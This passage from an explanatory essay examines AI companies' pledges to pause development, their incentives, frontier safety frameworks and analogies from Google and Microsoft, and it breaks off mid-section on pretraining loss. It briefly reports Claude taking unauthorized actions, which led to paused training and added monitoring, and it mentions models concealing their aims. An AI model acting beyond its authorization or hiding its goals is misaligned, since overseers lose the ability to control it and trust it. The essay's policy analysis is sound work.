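# Commitments to stop or pause AI development, and how they shape incentives inside AI companies

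## What is a commitment to stop or pause AI development?

A commitment to stop or pause AI development is a company's advance promise to halt certain work on an AI model if a stated event occurs, and not to resume it until the company has met a stated safety condition. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made such a promise in September 2023. In May 2024, sixteen developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a looser one. These commitments are voluntary and are meant to keep a company from building or using a model whose dangers it cannot yet control. They may also give people inside the company who want the next model a reason to get the safety work done, since the model has to wait for it.

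Developers build a large language model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses the most computing power. In it, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large body of data. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. The model's weights, a very large set of numbers, store what it has learned, so anyone who copies them has the model. Safety training offers little protection against a thief, who could remove the safe behaviour with further training. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) estimated that someone could almost certainly do this for under 1% of the original training cost.

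The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. The evaluations relevant to these commitments test for dangerous abilities, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen. Safeguards are protective measures against harm. Some limit what users can get out of a model (refusals, filters, log review), while others make the model's weights harder to steal.

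Bengio and colleagues also use a broader term, the if-then commitment. In their example, a developer promises to add security, deployment controls and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons of mass harm. This promise does not require the developer to stop anything. A halt commitment covers the case in which the model has that ability but the developer does not have the safeguards.

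### The five parts

A complete commitment to stop or pause AI development has five parts. The first is the trigger, the event or measurement that brings the commitment into force, usually an evaluation result. The second is the work that must stop. The third is the safety milestone the company must reach before resuming that work. The fourth is the person or body that decides whether the trigger has occurred and, later, whether the company has reached the milestone. The fifth is the terms of exit or amendment, which cover when the company may continue despite the trigger and how it may change the commitment.

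Larkfield, an invented company, has just finished training a model and plans to start pretraining a larger one on 1 April. Under its published policy, testers have every new model try to break into ten simulated corporate networks. If the model gets into three or more without human help, Larkfield will not release it or begin pretraining a larger one, though staff may keep using it if the company logs every session. Both can go ahead once no single employee can copy the weights and outside experts have tried for 200 hours to make the protected model attack a network and failed. The chief security officer calls the halt and the board ends it. The board can also amend the policy, but it must publish the change and its reasons 30 days ahead. The policy has no exception for a competitor getting ahead.

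On 10 March the model breaks into four of the ten networks, and the security officer calls the halt that afternoon. By late April the security team has set up a system that requires two people to approve access to the weights. But the outside experts get a working attack out of the model after 90 hours, so Larkfield's engineers rebuild the filter and the experts restart their 200 hours of testing. They finish in the last week of June, the board lifts the halt, and pretraining begins three months late.

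Much depends on details that look like minor drafting choices. If Larkfield had promised "adequate protection" instead of 200 hours, the failure at hour 90 would have led to an argument over whether the protection was still adequate. Without the notice period, the board could have raised the threshold from three break-ins to five on 11 March without breaking its own rules.

Precise commitments also have drawbacks. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic conceded that its original policy was ambiguous in places, but warned that overly specific requirements were unlikely to last while the research questions behind them stayed open. It thought that setting thresholds for test results in advance helps a company resist pressure to relax its standards when a product is due, though some thresholds may be crude or arbitrary. That seems right, and it means that a vague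 clause is not proof of bad faith, though it leaves more to the judgment of whoever is in charge at the time.

### Pretraining, internal use and release

A company can halt pretraining, internal deployment (use of the model by its own staff and systems) or public release. Which of these it should halt depends on the danger. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, gives the example of a model that could help someone develop a biological weapon. If the developer cannot stop users, including its own staff, from getting that help, it has to keep the model out of use. If its security is too weak to prevent theft, keeping the model out of use is not enough, because thieves could run it themselves. The developer should then protect the weights as well as it can and build no more models with such abilities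 until its security is good enough.

Halting pretraining hurts a company's competitive position more than its current income. The company can keep selling its existing products. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised that partners would keep access to current models during a pause, and that it would manage its finances so that it could afford one. But the next model is delayed, and the company has to find another use for the computing capacity reserved for it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei had some reason to make his own company's sacrifice sound large, but six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that short.

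Customers would not notice a halt to internal deployment, but staff, including those working on safety, would lose their most capable tool for writing code and running experiments. When it announced its policy, Anthropic (2023) maintained that working with frontier models was essential to developing new ways of reducing AI risk. If so, a complete ban on internal use could slow the safety work needed to end the halt. A company can instead halt only some internal uses. Gangwar (2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve future ones. A waiting period ends on a set date whether or not the safeguards are ready, so it is a weaker commitment than a halt that lasts until the company meets a safety milestone.

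A company that halts a model's public release has already paid to train it and earns nothing from it while rivals sell theirs. The company can still continue its research and use the model internally to build a successor. A promise that covers only release therefore does little about theft of the model, or about a model that misbehaves inside the company. METR (2025) compared the policies that developers had published by then and treated conditions for halting deployment plans as a separate component. OpenAI's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, has two levels. At "High" capability OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls, and at "Critical" it halts further development until these meet a stricter standard.

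### Moratoriums and one-off delays

A general moratorium would stop all AI developers at once, regardless of test results for any particular model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked for a temporary one in its 2023 open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. METR hoped that conditional halts would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was far too early to worry. If the evaluations are accurate, a conditional halt stops development only where dangerous abilities appear.

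A conditional commitment to pause depends on being able to tell when its condition has been met. METR acknowledged that the science of evaluating catastrophic risk was very new, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught the early signs without constant false alarms. A conditional commitment also binds only the company that made it. METR worried that cautious developers would slow down while incautious ones rushed ahead, and it suggested a narrow exit clause for that case. After readers objected to the first version of its proposal, METR added that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation. It also did not mean to suggest that conditional pauses were a good substitute for an immediate pause, if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

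In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wanted it to go more slowly. He believes that AI can be built safely, but wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a promise to stop, of a sort, but most of the details are missing. The trigger is a change of mind, and Amodei did not say who would judge that it had happened or under what condition development would restart.

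Companies also stop work without having promised to. In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend). According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026), he denied that any specific incident caused the delay and said Anthropic had recently decided it wanted a higher standard for the next generation.

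Other stops follow an incident. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described pauses in some training environments while Anthropic installed real-time monitoring and hardened the isolated systems in which it runs its models. Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams paused work on new features, so the disruption extended to people who weren't involved in the halted training. Stops like these may do as much for safety as a promised halt of the same length, but they don't give anyone a reason to prepare beforehand, because nobody knows the terms in advance.

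### Where the idea came from

METR published its proposal on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published its policy, but Anthropic credited METR with originating the idea. METR credited much of the thinking to the researcher Paul Christiano. A responsible scaling policy, as METR defines it, specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up until those protections improve. METR asked for limits, protections, evaluations, a planned response and accountability. Accountability included a process for changing the policy that was neither rushed nor opaque. For the most extreme capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought a developer might commit to an indefinite pause.

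Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered only catastrophic risks, by which Anthropic meant harm directly caused by a model on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic loosely based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) is a set of safeguards matched to what a model can do.

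| Level | What the model can do | Needed to train it or keep its weights | Needed to use it, inside or outside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Obviously no catastrophic harm (a chess program, say) | Nothing | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be of practical use | Security against opportunistic attackers; tests for signs of ASL-3 | Usage rules, training to refuse harmful requests, detection of misuse |
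| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or act autonomously at a low level | Security that non-state attackers are unlikely to beat and that states could beat only at significant expense | Intensive attempts by experts to draw out catastrophic help; automated detection; logs of internal use |
| ASL-4 | Left for later | Left for later | Left for later |

Anthropic classified Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2. It committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. The "and/or" reflects the columns of the table, since missing security measures would stop training and missing protections against misuse would delay deployment. Anthropic designed its tests to trigger somewhat below the level of ability that concerned it. It promised to run them every three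 months and at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better methods.

Leaving ASL-4 undefined was a weakness. Anthropic promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, which postponed choosing safeguards for the most dangerous systems until those systems were closer to being built. Anthropic was open about this and described the whole exercise as building the airplane while flying it.

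In the announcement, Anthropic made a claim about incentives that is central to much of the later debate. It wrote that the levels might require a temporary pause, but in a way that "directly incentivizes us to solve the necessary safety issues", since solving them would unlock further scaling. If other leading developers adopted the same scheme, competition might push them towards better safety. This was Anthropic's forecast about its own policy, made on the day it published the policy and before anyone had worked under it. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without sufficient safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

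The idea had spread beyond one company by 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen developers from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each developer agreed to publish a safety framework and set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. In the extreme, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds, according to the text archived in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

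The Seoul promise is weak when measured against the five parts. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges for itself whether the remaining risk falls below them. It may also change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed what he took to be commitments to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe. He added, in a statement printed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, by Bengio and colleagues' count. These frameworks differ in where they set thresholds, how often the company tests, and whether the most drastic step is to pause development or to delete the weights.

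## Why would the threat of a halt change what people in a company do?

An engineer who could improve an AI company's filter against dangerous requests could usually build a product for customers instead, and the product has a launch date and a manager waiting for it, which the filter often lacks. A halt commitment gives the filter a deadline, because the company can't train or release its next model until the filter is good enough. This is called a forcing function, which makes people do a task by blocking something they want until they have done it.

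Anthropic used the term in February 2026 when it looked back on its policy. It had hoped the policy would compel it to treat important safeguards as requirements for training and launching new models. It thought this had made their importance clear to a large and growing organisation and had sped up work on them.

### How the incentive works

A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest date it can finish. At Larkfield, the invented company from the previous section, the two-person approval system was ready by late April, but the filter didn't get through its 200 hours of outside attacks until the last week of June. An extra engineer on the filter might have brought pretraining forward by a week, but would have saved no time on the approval system. Without the policy, neither task would have been on the critical path, and pretraining would have begun on 1 April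 whatever state the filter was in.

The threat of a halt changes what other managers gain by helping the safety team. A research manager who lends it two people normally delays her own project to speed up somebody else's. But if her project is the next model, and work on it can't start until the safety team finishes a filter, lending them may be the fastest way to start. Nick Joseph, who led the training of Anthropic's models, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in August 2024 that Anthropic's safety teams were under the same pressure as its product teams, since being unable to deploy a model safely would keep the company from getting users and revenue. He liked that the test was whether the company had succeeded, not how much it had spent or whether it had tried. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards nine months later, so no launch had yet depended on them when Joseph spoke.

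A published condition can also settle arguments between teams. A filter needs engineers to fit it into the systems that serve customers, others to keep it cheap to run, and sales staff to deal with customers whose harmless requests it blocks. These people have different managers and different opinions about how dangerous the model is, so without a rule the safety team has to persuade each of them in turn. If the company has already committed to the work, the teams only have to decide how to do it. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025, thinks this kind of coordination accounted for a good deal of what Anthropic's policy achieved.

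Karnofsky also maintains that the forcing function never needed an ironclad promise. A company that has told the public what safe development requires would find it embarrassing to fall short of its own standard, and will work to avoid that even if nothing can stop it from continuing development. This seems right, so even a weak promise can change behaviour. But embarrassment depends on somebody noticing the failure, so the fear of it works best for standards that outsiders can check. A company can also avoid embarrassment by rewording the standard before the failure becomes obvious.

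### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the reasoning. They are not estimates for any real company.

Larkfield's managers expect their new model to break into enough of the test networks to trigger the policy. They are considering moving a group of engineers to the filter now, so that the halt will be shorter. The value of the move to Larkfield is

p × V × D

where p is the probability staff give to the company's enforcing the halt, V is the cost of a week's delay, and D is the number of weeks of delay that the work avoids. Let V be $200 million and D be 3. If the halt were certain, the work would be worth $600 million. If staff think enforcement is likely and put p at 0.8, the work is worth $480 million. If they expect the board to find a way round the policy and put p at 0.1, it is worth $60 million.

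The same engineers could earn Larkfield $100 million on another project. Safety work is worth more only if p × $600 million exceeds $100 million, so p must be above about 0.17.

Behaviour depends on whether staff believe the halt will be enforced, so a board that fully intends to enforce it but hasn't convinced anyone will get the behaviour that goes with a p of 0.1. D matters just as much. However certain the halt is, D is zero if the safety work isn't on the critical path, and close to zero if nobody knows how to reach the milestone. This fits with Karnofsky, who has come to think that the best forcing functions set ambitious but achievable targets. The calculation leaves out embarrassment. At a p of 0.1, Larkfield would have to value avoiding embarrassment at more than $40 million for safety work to be the better choice.

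The sum leaves out the harm that safety work prevents, and many people do the work to prevent that harm. It also counts money that goes to Larkfield and not to the manager who gives up the engineers. If her bonus depends on the other project, she may keep them even when p is high.

A bigger problem is that Larkfield can gain the $480 million without making the model any safer, because that figure is only the value of avoiding a three-week wait. Larkfield also avoids the wait if a repeat of the hacking test gives a more favourable result, or if the board agrees that 120 hours of outside attacks are enough. These options may also be cheaper. Suppose a few people whose work would be worth $10 million elsewhere spent their time seeking a softer rule or a better result instead, with an even chance of success.

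| Chance staff give to enforcement (p) | Net gain from safety work (costs $100 million) | Net gain from seeking a softer rule or result (costs $10 million, works half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | –$40 million | $20 million |
| 0.2 | $20 million | $50 million |
| 0.3 | $80 million | $80 million |
| 0.8 | $380 million | $230 million |

With these figures, a weak threat is enough to make people argue about the rule, but safety work becomes the better choice only when p rises above 0.3. Even at 0.8, arguing is still worthwhile, and since different people can do the arguing and the safety work, Larkfield may well end up with both. The two also affect each other. If the engineers on the filter hear that colleagues have an even chance of getting the rule relaxed, their own p falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which halves the value of their work.

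Some challenges to a test are legitimate, because tests raise false alarms and a company that never corrected them would waste months. But someone who has found a real fault in the test gains as much from a successful challenge as someone who only wants to launch, and both will make much the same argument.

### Time inconsistency, measurement and soft budgets

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why people may not believe a sensible plan. In one of their examples, a government would rather nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams and levees. But once people have built there, protecting them is the sensible thing to do. People foresee this and build anyway. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out.

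Larkfield's board is in a similar position. Before the model exists, the board benefits if staff believe in the halt, because they will prepare for it. Once the model has triggered the policy and the safeguards are behind schedule, it is too late to prepare, and enforcing the halt costs $200 million a week. Staff can foresee this, which lowers p. A larger V therefore may not strengthen the incentive, because it also gives the board more reason to back down.

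The comparison with the flood plain is inexact. A board that believes the model is dangerous has a reason to halt apart from keeping its word, and a board that expects to make more promises has to consider its reputation. So the problem is worst when the board privately doubts the danger. Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change, for instance by delaying new ones for two years. Larkfield requires 30 days' notice of a change, which would stop one made in a panic. But a board facing a three-month halt could give notice on the first day and still shorten the halt by two months.

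In 1991, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied workers who have several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on what the tests cover and less on encouraging curiosity. A stronger reward shifts more effort to the measured tasks. An employer who cares about the unmeasured tasks may therefore do better to pay a flat salary.

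A halt commitment gives a company a very strong incentive to meet the conditions for ending the halt. For Larkfield, hundreds of millions of dollars depend on one test, the 200 hours of outside attacks on its filter. Its engineers will harden the filter against the kinds of attack that outside experts try. Nobody has a comparable test for whether the model conceals its aims, so research on that question does nothing to shorten the halt and may lose staff to work that does. The filter improves without anyone cheating, but the company may still be less safe overall than if it had spread the same effort more widely. Adding conditions to the milestone helps only to the extent that someone can measure them.

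Around 1980, the Hungarian economist János Kornai described the "soft budget constraint" on state-owned firms in socialist economies. If a firm lost money, the state would usually cover the loss with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit, so its managers had more to gain from winning favor with officials than from cutting costs. Announcing that the next failing firm would have to close made little difference if the state had rescued all the others.

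In a halt commitment, the budget is time. Suppose one team gets an extra month for its safeguards, another gets a temporary exemption, and the board lowers a threshold because the test looks too sensitive. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they lead staff to conclude that milestones are negotiable and that it makes sense to have a good negotiator represent their team. A team that gave up features to finish its safeguards on time will feel foolish, and probably won't do it again. In the worked example, every concession lowers p and raises the odds that the next request for a softer rule will succeed.

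### Google's error budgets

Google uses a smaller and more routine version of the same arrangement to run its online services. It judges product developers largely on how fast they release new code, and site reliability engineers, who keep the services running, on how reliable those services are. Every release risks a failure, so the reliability engineers have reason to resist the developers' push for faster releases. According to *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, teams usually settle such conflicts informally and can rarely show that the outcome reflects more than the engineers' negotiating skills.

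Google replaced this bargaining with an error budget. Product managers set a target, such as answering 99.999% of queries in a quarter, and a monitoring system counts the failures. The remaining 0.001% is the budget, and a fault that loses 0.0002% of queries uses a fifth of it. While any budget is left, developers may release new code. If failures use it up, releases stop while the team puts more effort into testing and resilience. Google reports that when the budget runs low, developers themselves push for more testing, because they don't want to stall their own launch. It says this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

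Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, wrote out the rule for a game service. If failures over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all changes except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within its target. With a target of 99.9% and a million requests, the budget is 1,000 errors. During the halt, the team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget, but may keep building features if the cause was a company-wide network problem. If people disagree about the calculation or the response, the chief technology officer decides. Thurgood described the halt as permission to concentrate on reliability rather than a punishment. That permission is useful to engineers who already wanted to do that work.

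Google tries other steps before a freeze. In one team's escalation policy, as Google Cloud summarises it, an automatic alert goes out first, and then the reliability engineers ask the developers for help. The engineers block releases only when the team has used up 30 days' error budget without finding the cause. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, call a freeze a last resort and suggest milder steps, such as raising reliability work from 5% of a team's time to 50% until the service recovers. They also describe an override, called a silver bullet, that lets product managers release a critical feature during a freeze. To keep overrides rare, the company treats each one as a failure and requires an inquiry into the cause.

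The measuring period can matter as much as the target. If the budget resets every calendar month, an overspend on the first day freezes releases for the whole month, while one on the 28th may not delay the team at all. Hilton and colleagues prefer a rolling 30-day window, so that the date of an overspend doesn't matter. Under that rule, one very bad day can freeze a service for a month. They concede that this may be unacceptable in practice, and in that case ask for a drastic slowdown instead. So even Google's engineers, with a clear rule and modest stakes, expect the company to bend the rule when the delay becomes too burdensome.

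Freezes can also cause problems. If developers keep writing features that they can't release, the changes pile up, and some of them break when they all go out together. Hilton and colleagues have seen this after the freezes that Google imposes around Black Friday and New Year, and they expect unusually many failures in the following week. A halt can likewise lead to problems later if it blocks a launch without moving people to the work needed to lift the halt.

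There is little published evidence on whether error budgets work. Google's chapter explains why they should and says that they do, but doesn't compare services with and without them. McCoy and Forsgren (2020), in *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, surveyed 572 professionals for Google and the publisher O'Reilly. About 46% used reliability targets, and 90% of those took some action after missing one. The most common action was an internal step without disciplinary consequences, and the figures don't show how many firms froze releases. About 12% reviewed their targets after overspending the budget, which may have corrected some bad targets and relaxed some good ones.

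Google openly acknowledges that a team that has trouble launching features may choose to loosen its target. This is reasonable for a game or a photo album, because the product improves faster even if some users are annoyed, and Google bears most of the consequences if it gets the balance wrong. An AI company that loosened a safety threshold because the threshold was delaying launches would be putting other people at risk. Its staff would also find it harder to judge whether a halt would be enforced, because one may come up only once in several years, while a team that releases code every day soon finds out whether the reliability engineers will really stop it.

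### Microsoft's 2002 halt

Error budgets work mainly through the threat of a freeze. Microsoft's halt to Windows development is better evidence of what an actual stop can do, because the company ordered it at short notice and hadn't promised it in advance. The Code Red and Nimda worms struck in 2001, and by the end of that year Microsoft's security staff had decided that the next Windows releases needed much more work. In January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, sent employees a memo saying that when they faced a choice between adding features and resolving security issues, "we need to choose security", as quoted by Computerworld.

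Microsoft's Windows division suspended new code for its next server system, Windows .NET Server, later renamed Windows Server 2003. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002) reports that the halt was planned to last one month. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, told DevX that his colleagues prepared by writing criteria for signing off code and building a database to ensure that an individual developer signed off every file in Windows. In the last week of January they trained 8,500 people in ten sessions. From 1 February everyone worked only on security, starting with threat modelling (working out how an attacker might get at each part of the system) and then reviewing code and testing attacks.

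In a July 2002 email quoted in CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report*, Gates said that more than 8,500 Microsoft engineers had put their development work on hold, and that the halt had taken nearly twice the planned 30 days and cost over $100 million. *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) treated that sum as the cost of six months of security work, most of it spent on the halt. Even if all of it was spent on the halt, it comes to about $12,000 per engineer, which looks more like two months' wages than the full cost of delaying Windows. A year later, Microsoft (2003) gave larger figures of more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks.

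The company extended the halt to other products. Lipner said the teams behind SQL Server, Exchange, Office and others each stopped for one to two months, at different times up to June or July. Microsoft did not always choose the most secure option. It says developers wanted to remove some old features from Windows Server 2003, but customers still relied on them, so it kept the features, switched them off by default and warned customers that later versions would drop them.

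Microsoft's results look good in the figures it published in 2004. They show 40 security bulletins rated critical or important in the first 320 days of Windows 2000 Server, and 9 in the first 320 days of Windows Server 2003. Bulletins for SQL Server fell from 13 in the 15 months before its security update to 3 in the 15 months after, and those for Exchange fell from 7 to 1 over periods of 21 months.

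It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from the halt, because Microsoft also introduced training, better tools for scanning code, changes to its compilers and safer default settings, and it had no comparable product that it left alone. A bulletin records a flaw that somebody found, so the count depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many flaws there were. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when it released Windows 2000, and assigned them afterwards. Lipner and Howard, who helped run the programme, found the results encouraging but thought it too early for conclusive claims (*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, 2005). Russ Cooper, an outsider who had long followed Microsoft's security, was less satisfied and wanted the company to do more (*Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress*, Redmond Channel Partner, 2003).

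The evidence that the halt changed what people did is much stronger. Thousands of engineers who normally wrote features spent two months looking for security flaws, and Lipner doubted that every development group would have focused on security without the company-wide initiative. Lipner and Howard say that these efforts significantly affected teams' plans and schedules, and would have been much harder without active support from top management. In the worked example's terms, p was close to 1 because Gates had given the order himself and the halt had already begun.

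In 2004 Microsoft turned the one-off effort into a permanent process. Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine, in *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, that the leadership meeting about it ended early, after the chief executive, Steve Ballmer, announced that they were going to do it and would not discuss it further. Most new software then had to go through a final review by a security team independent of the developers. This was closer to a halt commitment, because teams knew about the review from the start of a project and could prepare for it. The reviewers gave senior management an overall picture of how well the software would withstand attack rather than a simple pass or fail, which left room for judgment and presumably for argument.

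### Measuring the milestone

Google's rule works smoothly largely because a machine can count failed requests. A service that handles a million requests and fails on 1,000 of them produces plenty of data every month, and neither the developers nor the reliability engineers control the count. Microsoft had a harder task. Lipner and Howard acknowledged that software security was very difficult to measure reliably, so the company used substitutes such as the share of engineers it had trained and the rate at which people found flaws after release. It decided when to end the 2002 halt by checking, file by file, whether people had done the work. That is easier to check than whether the software is secure, but Joseph was glad to avoid this kind of measure because it rewards effort rather than results.

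AI companies want to know whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe that has never happened, so they have no failure rate to measure. They also can't release the model and see how many flaws turn up, as Microsoft could, so they have to rely on tests. Anthropic has said that the science of evaluating models isn't developed enough to give conclusive answers. If Larkfield's outside experts spend 200 hours without a successful attack, Larkfield learns only that those experts didn't find one in that time. A criminal group with six months and a different method might. The safety team can fairly argue that the filter needs more testing, and the product team that it has met the published standard. Each week of delay costs $200 million, so the product team has the stronger incentive to press its case.

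## What triggers a halt, what ends it, and what lets a company out?

Larkfield's policy specifies exact numbers of break-ins and testing hours, and a notice period. Real frameworks are rarely this precise. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments and twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

The table sets out the terms of five frameworks in their 2025 editions.

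| Framework | Trigger | Work stopped | Safety milestone | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | High: release. Critical: further development too | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm; OpenAI had yet to write the Critical standard | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival goes ahead without comparable safeguards |
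| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | Release, and large-scale internal use for some AI research abilities | A company body accepts a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable) | The February 2025 edition said adoption might depend on whether other developers did the same |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | High: significant help towards a catastrophe. Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" one | High: release. Critical: development | Measures that bring the risk down to "moderate" | No competitor clause, but "uniquely" depends on what else is available |
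| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently mitigate | Development and deployment | Mitigation practices that have caught up with the risk | No competitor clause, but Microsoft compares a model with tools already available |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | Dishonest answers at least half the time on a public honesty test, or answers to at least 1 in 20 forbidden requests | Release; xAI "may" also shut down a running system | Scores back within the limits | The word "may" |

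xAI's trigger is the easiest to check, but it is lenient. A model that lied 49% of the time on the honesty test would pass. Microsoft promises to stop the most work, but only once Microsoft has concluded that it can't control a risk, and a team that wants to continue can always propose another mitigation to try. OpenAI's Critical level has a different weakness. Until OpenAI writes the standard, staff who want to shorten a future halt don't know what to build.

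### A study of twelve frameworks

For the nonprofit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies had collectively already written much better terms than any one of them had adopted.

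Under the benchmark, a company whose protections can't match a set level of danger should pause development or deployment until they can. No developer scored above 50% for having a policy to pause development. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for drastic steps such as a pause, and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

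These scores are for documents, and a company with a vague framework may still be careful in practice. The benchmark also comes from an earlier SaferAI proposal that shares an author with the study, so a low score partly reflects disagreement with SaferAI about what a framework is for. But the finding about wording is easy to confirm by reading the frameworks. The wording matters for incentives because an engineer who reads that the company "may consider" a pause has little reason to rearrange the year's work to avoid one.

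Companies also revise their commitments. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic, the top scorer, dropped its pledge to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. They recommend change logs that explain each revision, because outsiders otherwise can't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat.

### Competitor exit clauses

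METR had suggested a narrow exit clause in 2023, and Anthropic's first policy included a very narrow one. Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under the much broader clause in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

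OpenAI added its clause in April 2025. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that reducing its safeguards doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the reduction. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

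The case for such clauses is that one company's restraint may protect nobody if a dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. The clause may even discourage recklessness, since a rival that skips its safeguards can't count on the cautious company to stay paused. But it also weakens the incentive to prepare. Suppose Larkfield adopted one, and its staff had previously put the probability of enforcement at 0.8. If they thought a rival was more than about 63% likely to trigger the clause, they would gain more from seeking a softer rule than from safety work. Staff would also have a new way to shorten a halt, by collecting evidence that a competitor is careless.

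The breadth of the clause therefore matters a great deal. Hardly anyone planning a product launch would count on a rogue state bringing the world to the edge of catastrophe. They could much more safely count on a competitor having weaker safeguards when the leading companies are a few months apart. OpenAI's conditions preserve part of the incentive, because a public announcement is embarrassing and OpenAI still has to do better than the rival. If every company adopted that last condition, it would also stop a downward spiral, since no company's safeguards could fall below those of the least careful developer. But the condition requires very little if that developer has almost no safeguards.

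A framework can have the same effect without a competitor clause. Meta and Microsoft assess what a model adds to the tools people already have. Once a rival has released a model that helps with cyberattacks, the next equally capable model adds little, so it may never trigger the policy. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken across the industry. This seems a more serious problem than an explicit clause, because nobody has to announce an exception and outsiders would have trouble noticing it.

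### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a trigger that doesn't depend on testing for any particular danger. He argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss is the average, over N tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

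loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

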